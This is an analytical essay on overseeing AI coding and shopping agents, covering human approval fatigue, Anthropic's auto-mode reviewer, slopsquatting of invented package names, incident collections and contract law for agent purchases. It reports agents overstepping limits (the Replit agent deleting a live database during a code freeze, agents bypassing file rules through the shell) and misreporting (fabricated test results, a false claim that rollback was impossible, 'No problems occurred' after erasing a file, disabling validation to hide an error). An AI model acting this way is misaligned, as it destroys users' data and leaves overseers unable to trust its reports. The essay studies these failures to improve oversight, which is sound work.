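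To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 80% to 70%, the trial would need about 290 wrong answers in each group. With 10,000 answers a month and 2% of them wrong, three groups would take a little over four months. The shop could also compare answers about refunds with answers about delivery times, where mistakes matter less. None of the studies in the review varied the type of content, so nobody knows whether people check more when the subject is risky.

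## Whether reviewers catch dangerous actions

Approving an agent's actions, like reading a chatbot's answers, requires a person to spot a rare bad output among many good ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people mostly can't do this, though the case for requiring approval assumes they can. In a controlled study, people blocked about one dangerous command in seven, while auto mode, the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent, blocked about nine in ten. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the agent and wants it to run longer without stopping.

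### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic infers that many of them click without reading. Anthropic may be right, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is safe. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily dangerous, but since so few actions are irreversible, even a perfect reviewer would probably approve almost everything.

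If one request in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who blocks all the dangerous requests and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of requests, the same as a reviewer who approves all the dangerous requests and blocks 3% of the safe ones.

When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans than at single commands. Perhaps they do, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If someone objects to 3% of single steps and rejects any plan that contains such a step, then for plans of 16 steps

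share of plans rejected = 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Users' settings are better evidence that many people don't want to review each command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to permit nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

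*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 80 of them to actions that were approved automatically, without a prompt.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

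The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
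| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care.

The comparison also leaves out safe commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode raises false alarms. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier put that rate at 0.4% in real use. If that still holds, auto mode wrongly stops about 4 in 1,000 safe commands, which most users would probably accept.

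Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, its percentage would fall without any reduction in harm.

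### What the misses would cost

These rates can be used to calculate the expected financial loss. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, 0.1% of them are dangerous, and each dangerous one that runs costs £500. Ten commands are then dangerous, and each one that reviewers miss adds £500 to the expected loss.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands that run, out of ten | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 8.6 | £4,320 |
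| Auto mode | 1.1 | £550 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 0.95 | £475 |
| Both, using the counts from the study | 1.04 | £520 |

The third row multiplies the two miss rates, 0.864 and 0.11. This assumes that people are as good at catching the commands auto mode misses as the ones it catches, but in the study, testers blocked 15% of the commands auto mode also blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Both probably miss dangerous commands that look routine. People might do even worse if they knew software had already checked the command, but the study did not test this.

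Adding a person to auto mode therefore saves about £30 in this example, but the review costs about £180. This assumes the person is paid £13 an hour and spends five seconds on each of the 10,000 commands, or nearly 14 hours in total. The review could still be worthwhile if the few commands that only people catch are much more costly than average, but Anthropic's counts don't include the size of the harm.

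### Approval fatigue

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without scrutiny. Anthropic's testers fit this description, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

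Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands. They approved about 83% of them early in the session and about 86% overall. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the raw command, which Wang and colleagues say is all that most approval prompts show.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so an average across all prompts may understate their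 attention to the risky ones. One interviewee complained that an agent stops saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, since users may approve actions only because they are tired or facing a deadline. Software that learned from those approvals would give the agent permissions that its user had never considered.

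In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving actions without a close look more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

Reviewers can also miss the problem when they check carefully. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers tasks in which an agent's code contained a hidden error but passed the tests provided. The programmers checked further in 65 of 71 cases but fixed the error in only 28. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

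### Experienced users

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

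Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions may improve the work without preventing much harm. An interruption also cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

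The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study followed people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

### Rules that users write

If people approve too much in the moment, they might do better by deciding in advance which actions to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

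One group approved or denied each action. In another group, a model let eight of the harmless actions run and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. People in the last group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when asked |
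|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules blocked dangerous actions least often. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference between them and the group with the model was less certain.

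The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. Every request to read private information was excessive, so "never" would have blocked only excessive requests, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Seventeen of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

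Yan could not establish why this group approved more. People who had chosen "never" did not get a request, so those who answered the prompts were more permissive. That raises the approval rate, but it doesn't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Yan also added participants to this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have approved actions more readily than they would in real life.

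### Fewer and clearer requests

Defenders of human approval can attribute these results to a bad way of asking for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The person who gets five requests can read each one, but the person who gets 500 is likely to approve a malicious action mixed in with the routine ones, so asking more often can make a system less safe.

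Whether it does depends on which actions the software refers. If s is the share of dangerous actions that reach the person and h is the share of those that the person blocks, then

share of dangerous actions caught = s × h

At the rates in Anthropic's study, a tired reviewer who sees every action catches 5% of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer blocks 17% of the dangerous ones they see. If software chooses which actions to refer, the fresh reviewer catches more than the tired one only when the software refers at least 29% of the dangerous actions. Clearer requests could help much more than rest. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action and blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, and people who saw the consequence screen designed by Hossain and colleagues blocked about 76% of unsafe requests. A reviewer who blocks 60% would catch more than the tired reviewer even if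 the software referred only about 8% of the dangerous actions.

These higher rates may partly reflect how common the bad requests were. They made up seven of the 18 requests in Yan's study and half of those in the other study, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one among dozens. In Yan's study, people blocked no more of the excessive requests when the model removed eight harmless ones from the list. But 18 requests is too few to tire many people, so this is only weak evidence against the reply.

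Feedback might keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Some of that gain may have come from practice. The effect of an obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though that second comparison included only six people.

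Defenders could also combine software and human reviewers, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, and send people only the doubtful cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode's misses are commands it allowed, so people may not see them if it refers only the commands it was unsure about. Sending every high-stakes action to a person, whatever the software decides, would avoid this problem but create more requests.

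### A model with its own blind spots

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistake for every user. If it wrongly treats one kind of deletion as safe, it may allow that deletion at thousands of companies on the same day, whereas different human reviewers make different mistakes. The company that supplies the agent also supplies its reviewer, so the two may share some weaknesses.

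The reviewer's accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Ji and colleagues tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with the 17% Anthropic reported for real use. They attribute the gap to the difference in tasks. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company to test whether hidden instructions could make the agent do serious harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But in the same company's tests without auto mode, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

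In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. In the meantime, he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage if either a person or auto mode fails to stop a dangerous action.

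Users already rely on the automated reviewer. By November 12, 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### An independent trial

Researchers with no stake in the product could settle much of this by testing reviewers during people's ordinary work. They would randomly assign consenting users to one of four arrangements: the user approves every command, software alone reviews commands, the user approves only a few consequential actions described in plain language, or software review is combined with those few approvals. At a random point over several weeks, each person's agent would appear to propose one dangerous action that could not run. If the software neither blocked the action nor referred it to the person, that would count as a miss.

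The planted actions should include ambiguous ones, and the company that makes the reviewer should not see them beforehand. The researchers would also need to record how many safe actions each arrangement stopped, how much time it took, and how much harm each missed action would have done. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 89% from one of 80%, they would need about 250 people in each group, or about 1,000 in total, which is slightly fewer than Anthropic recruited.

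Companies would have good reason to keep asking people to approve actions if reviewers who received a few clear requests caught dangerous ones that the software missed. In Anthropic's study, testers caught six commands out of 1,053 that auto mode had allowed. If reviewers added that little even with a few clear requests, it would be better to use their time to decide what the agent can access.

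## Which errors pass automated checks

Human reviewers miss many errors, and invented package names are a good test of how much fixed rules can catch. A rule that rejects any package missing from the registry is easy to write and stops almost all invented names, but it misses the dangerous ones, which attackers have already registered.

### How an invented name becomes an installation

Programmers build most software from packages, which are code that other people have published. Python programmers get them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. The command "pip install", followed by a name, installs whatever package PyPI holds under that name.

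Language models often include package installation commands in the code they generate, and sometimes the package doesn't exist. If a developer or an agent runs the command, the installation fails, which wastes a minute. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name with the package registry, which doesn't review first uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, note which package names they invent and register one with malicious code inside. The same command then installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

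When a model names a package that doesn't exist, its output is false. The output becomes true, and dangerous, only when an attacker registers a package under that name.

### How often models invent names

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 answers, the share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

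Spracklen and colleagues put the same questions to 16 older models in 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of package names on average, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. The newer commercial models are therefore no better than the best older one. Models with downloadable weights seem to have improved much more, from an average of 21.7% to 4.8%, but Churilov tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov also did not test agents that look packages up before naming them, which could avoid many of these errors.

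Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented. These account for less than 5% of the distinct invented names, but about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of all four companies that make the models.

These figures come from version 4 of the study, published in November 2026, which corrects the earlier versions. Churilov had previously compared names with lists from 2025, and so counted some newer packages as invented. The earlier versions also confused the name used to install a package with the name used to load it. For example, a Python programmer who installs "opencv-python" correctly loads it by writing "import cv2". Checking every name against the live registries and removing these cases lowered each model's rate by about a fifth and cut the shared names from 127 to 104. For Claude Haiku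 4.5, 189 of the 1,394 supposed inventions were correct code of this kind. A company whose own check made the same mistake would regularly block correct code.

### Why a registry lookup is not enough

The obvious check, looking up a package in the registry and stopping if it doesn't exist, catches nearly all invented names but prevents almost none of the expected loss. Installing a nonexistent package would have failed anyway. The check passes every invented name that an attacker has registered, and those are the only invented names that can install anything harmful.

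Such registrations are uncommon. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within six months. One of the 25 had contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for that whole period, but people registered only one of them, also about 1%. The comparison included too few names to rule out a moderate effect of publication. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

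Suppose a company's agents try to install 10,000 packages, 4.5% of the names are invented, and someone has registered 1% of the invented names. Checking whether each name exists in the registry stops about 445 installations that would have failed anyway, but allows four or five packages that nobody at the company meant to use.

A second check could look for signs that a registered package is suspicious. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built one for small models that people run on their own computers. It raised 179 flags, half of them for names that already existed on PyPI, and they conclude that a lookup alone would have missed that half. This probably overstates the danger, because they had not audited the packages and 36 of the flags were for "pil", which may often have come from correct code. Programmers load the image package Pillow by writing "import PIL". The check also relied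 mainly on whether a package had a listed maintainer and a link to the code-sharing site GitHub. A legitimate new package may have neither, and an attacker can add a link.

A company could instead allow only packages that its staff have already approved. This blocks invented package names, whether or not anyone has registered them, but developers have to wait for approval of anything new. A real package can still be the wrong one. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that added a real Amazon package to a live service without checking that the package worked there, and the service crashed.

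### Commands with effects that nobody foresaw

Checks on commands have a similar weakness, because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives many examples, drawn from 290 reports that people posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the reports, 207 describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest describe weaknesses. Among the 207, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent.

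Most reports had more than one cause. The model's output contributed to 168 reports, the software around the model to 218 and the user's review to 105. The most common problem with the output was an action that didn't match what the user wanted, such as deleting files the user had asked to archive.

The surrounding software often had rules that covered only one way of doing something. In 77 reports, rules on the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to commands it ran through the shell. If the built-in tool blocked access to a file, the agent could still print its contents with the command "cat". In 52 reports, some of which may be among those 77, a filter checked the text of a command but not its effects. For example, a filter that blocks the deletion command "rm" does not block a Python program that deletes the same file.

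Users also had difficulty telling what a command would do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the approval prompt doesn't show. The agent may have no more information than the user. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell interprets "~" as that folder. The command was valid, and the user's account had permission to run it.

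The agent also often failed to detect the damage afterwards, because a command can delete a file without printing anything. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one report, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Most users noticed the damage immediately.

Researchers built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and lists which files each command changed. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents used the list to find and reverse the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so it was up to the user to reject them. The system has to block access to secrets in advance, because nobody can reverse a leak.

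### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had already declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

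The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data.

A format check would have passed the deletion because the commands were valid. The reports describe the freeze only as an instruction to the agent, with nothing in the software to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which Masad said would prevent this "categorically". Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

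Separating the databases is a good fix because the software doesn't have to determine whether a deletion is a mistake. The same command would now destroy only test data. But the separation would not have caught the false claim about recovery, which Lemkin could check by trying the rollback. If he had believed the claim, he could have lost the data.

The agent also output that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence, like Bard's statements about itself in the Starbuck case, though some coverage repeated it as an explanation. The agent's access better explains how the deletion was possible.

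### What collections of incidents can show

The Replit case was unusual mainly for its publicity. Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports from the public pages of 13 coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures, none involving a deliberate attack. They rated nearly 60% of the failures as high or critical in severity. In 221 cases the agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint, in 134 it destroyed data or code, and in 100 it got around an access restriction. In 86 it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. A case could count in several categories.

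Only one of the 547 complaints involved an invented package, which suggests that a company that checks only for invented names would miss most of what people complain about. The low count doesn't show that such errors are harmless, because few people would report a failed installation as a safety problem, and the victim of a successful attack might never trace it to a coding assistant.

Some failures pass automated checks, which makes the checks less useful. One agent responded to an error by disabling the code that was supposed to validate the data, which removed both the error message and the protection. In another case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month, and the developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. Testing whether the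 service worked would not have caught the overspending.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) holds 487 records compiled from public sources. It separates realised harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone only proved that harm was possible. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm. In another 2025 case, researchers found that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts as demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer.

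| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack, or attempted attack, in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but that share depends mostly on how many security researchers' findings the registry includes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share is 24%, rising to 40% without records from the ten websites that supplied the most. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating the share as the risk of using an agent. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

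Collections like these mostly leave out cases where a check worked. Suppose agents generate 1,000 destructive commands, a filter stops 950, and users report ten of the 50 that get through. The collection then contains ten failures and no successes. It would look the same if the filter had stopped nothing and users had reported only one failure in 100. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguard performed.

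Incident collections are more useful for finding what tests leave out. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains only attacks, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a database when no one is attacking.

### When one model reads another's output as fact

A company might use a second model to check the first for errors that fixed rules miss. Many systems also have several agents pass work to each other. Suppose one of the shop's agents wrongly writes "A17 came back on time" and another issues refunds. The shop's date rule would catch the error, but a refund agent that reads only that sentence has no evidence that it is wrong.

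In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in groups of agents and counted how many came to repeat or rely on it. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents did, depending on how the researchers had connected them. The share was highest when every message went through a central agent.

They model the spread one round at a time. If s is the chance that an agent currently accepts the claim, δ is the chance that it drops the claim, and f is the chance that an agent without the claim picks it up, then

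s in the next round = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × f

With k neighbours that already accept the claim, each with a chance β of passing it on,

f = 1 − (1 − β)^k

When all the agents could talk to each other, the researchers estimated that an agent had a 37% chance per round (β = 0.37) of picking up the claim from a neighbour that had accepted it. With three such neighbours, the chance would be 75%. The model treats each neighbour as a separate source, though all of them may be repeating the same mistake. Across the different layouts, the estimated chance of an agent dropping the claim after accepting it (δ) was never above 2.5% per round.

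A model that checks other models' work can still miss errors when it has the original evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read true information that the researchers used to make rumours seem credible. By majority vote, the agents accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the models. Another model, which could read both the agents' reports and the original information, still accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

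*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, evidence against the error was available before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The paper estimates that an independent reviewer reading the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but it did not test such a reviewer, and a language model did the labelling. The rumour experiment is another reason for caution about that estimate. However, the rumours were harder to catch than most ordinary mistakes, so the true figure could be well above what that experiment suggests.

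Because every run in that study had failed, its results also can't show how often agents correct each other. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) points out that a later agent may repeat, soften or correct a false claim. This is hard to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that an automated judge had counted some agents as wrong when they were reporting a teammate's error. Xie and colleagues avoided this by leaving out mentions that explicitly rejected the planted claim.

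A second model can also make the same mistake independently. When a small Llama model kept producing suspicious package names, Raj and Sahu gave the question to a larger Llama model, whose answers failed the same check in 71 of 85 cases. They expect a model from another family to do better, but did not test one. Switching to another supplier's model might help, but all of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, which suggests that some shared errors would remain.

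### Form, permission, fact and intent

The errors in these studies need different checks:

| Kind of error | Example | What can catch it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A refund amount written as "about a hundred" | A schema | A wrong amount in the right format |
| Permission | An agent in development deletes live data | Access limits that the model's output cannot change | Damage to files the agent is allowed to edit |
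| Fact | A refund for goods that came back late | A comparison with a reliable record | Claims with no record, or with a record that an attacker can alter |
| Intent | A $375-a-month database for a small dataset | A spending limit, or a preview for the person who set the task | Wishes that nobody has stated, if the person misses the problem |

An invented package name is an error of fact, and checking it against the package registry is unreliable because strangers can add packages to it. A shop's order records are a much better check on a refund, provided that neither customers nor the model can edit them.

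Errors of intent are the hardest for fixed rules to catch, but a user can prevent some of them by enforcing instructions through permissions. In 56 of the 290 reports about files, the agent did not follow the user's instruction. In 28 of those, the software had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long session to fit the model's limits. A lock on the database would have stayed in place however long the session lasted.

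That works only for wishes the user thinks of in advance. Lemkin knew he wanted a freeze, so software could have enforced it. The developer with the $2,400 bill may never have thought to set a spending limit, but would probably have objected to $375 a month if the agent had shown the price before creating the database.

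## When an agent's purchase or agreement binds its user

Some of the mistakes that get past every check are purchases, which immediately affect someone outside the conversation. Air Canada had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misled, but that mistake was the airline's own. When a customer's own agent orders the wrong thing, the seller may have done nothing wrong, and cancelling costs money if the seller has packed and posted the order before the customer notices.

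Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a printer for under £200, and the agent orders one at £200 a month for two years, or £4,800 in total. The order is in a valid format and comes from her account. Whether the order binds her depends mainly on whether the law treats it as hers and on what the seller could have known.

### An early case about a computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit held State Farm to its computer's renewal of a car insurance policy, but the decision is narrower than its famous line about man's fault suggests. Alfred Bockhorst's policy had lapsed when he had an accident that killed a pedestrian, at about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, 1969. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium and told the company's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when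 the cheque had arrived, and the computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

State Farm argued that an automatic process had renewed the policy, so the company had never chosen to cover the accident. The court disagreed because Bockhorst had hidden nothing, and several employees knew about the accident days before the notice went out. State Farm had failed to enter that information into its computer. The printer's buyer is in a better position than State Farm because she gave her agent the right instruction.

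### Statutes on electronic agents

Every American state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, which is a tool of its user. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

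The Act also protects people who make mistakes. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated website that gives her no chance to correct the number, she can cancel. She has to tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract, but the customer doesn't have it if the site has a confirmation screen.

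However, the right covers only errors that the individual makes. The comments class an electronic agent's own error as a system error and usually leave it to the general law of mistake. A customer who types an extra zero may therefore be able to cancel, while one whose agent adds the zero has no special protection. That distinction made sense when usually only the seller's side was automated, but it makes less sense when both sides use software.

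A Virginia statute on transactions in software and other computer information is worded more broadly. Its section *Electronic error; consumer defenses* covers errors in a message "created by a consumer using an information processing system" when there was no reasonable way to catch them. A court could perhaps apply that to an agent's order for software, but probably not to an order for a printer, which isn't computer information.

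### The UN's rule on unexpected actions

In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact if they wish. According to its guide to the law (UNCITRAL, 2025), an automated system's action counts under article 7 as the action of whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This rule prevents anyone from treating the software itself as the buyer, but it doesn't settle who has to pay.

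Under Article 8, the seller may not rely on an agent's action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The article is optional because some of those preparing the law thought that existing contract law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it.

The first condition could be hard for users of language models to meet. Providers often warn that their agents make mistakes, and a seller could argue that a buyer who had read the warning should have expected a mistake. The buyer could reply that she expected some mistakes, but not that the agent would commit her to a two-year contract. According to the guide, the test depends on all the circumstances, including the type of transaction, and information about a system may not be decisive if its user can't readily understand it.

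### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case on mistakes in trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there with software that normally based its prices on other traders' orders. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, if there were too few orders to go by.

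In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of its exchange's orders, so those orders stopped. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price. The customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

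Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers were mistaken about the price. In Singapore, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, or in some cases if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened.

The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the code until the trade. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and had set it to take advantage of them. The judges accepted that he had set it mainly to keep the software running and protect the company. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the contract.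 The court held Quoine liable for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, argued that the test should be what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen's email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought that B2C2 should not keep a windfall it had immediately recognised as the result of an error.

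Mance's test is fairer in an extreme case like this one. The majority's test gives traders more certainty, since nobody can reopen a deal merely because it looks strange afterwards. But the majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which produce the same output from the same input. A language model may not, and nobody programmed the printer agent to choose a monthly plan. The developer trained the model without knowing about this purchase, and the user wrote one sentence. It would be more useful to ask what the seller's staff knew when they designed their checkout, and what information the checkout received.

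### The printer at £200 a month

The user authorised her agent to buy one printer for less than £200. If she had sent a friend to the shop with that instruction and the friend had signed up for a monthly plan, the plan would normally bind her only if the friend had apparent authority. If the law treats the software agent as a tool, the order counts as her own, so she can't argue that the agent lacked authority. To get out of the plan, she would have to show that she made the kind of mistake that undoes a contract. Treating software as a tool does help customers when a company's chatbot misleads them.

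What the seller could know depends on what its system received:

| What the seller had | Could it have known? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order for a clearly advertised monthly plan | No | The plan binds the user |
| An order with a signed limit of "one payment, under £200" | Yes, by comparing the two | She has a good case under article 8, where a country has enacted it |
| An order from a page designed to hide "a month" from agents | Yes, because it set the trap | She has a good case even under the majority's test in *Quoine* |

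Neither the American Act nor the Model Law governs a purchase in Britain, where consumers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days. Cancelling would solve the problem if she noticed it in time. But the first charge on her bank statement would be £200, close to what she expected to pay, so she might not notice until the second. By then she would have paid £400, and the seller could no longer sell the printer as new.

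### Signed purchase mandates

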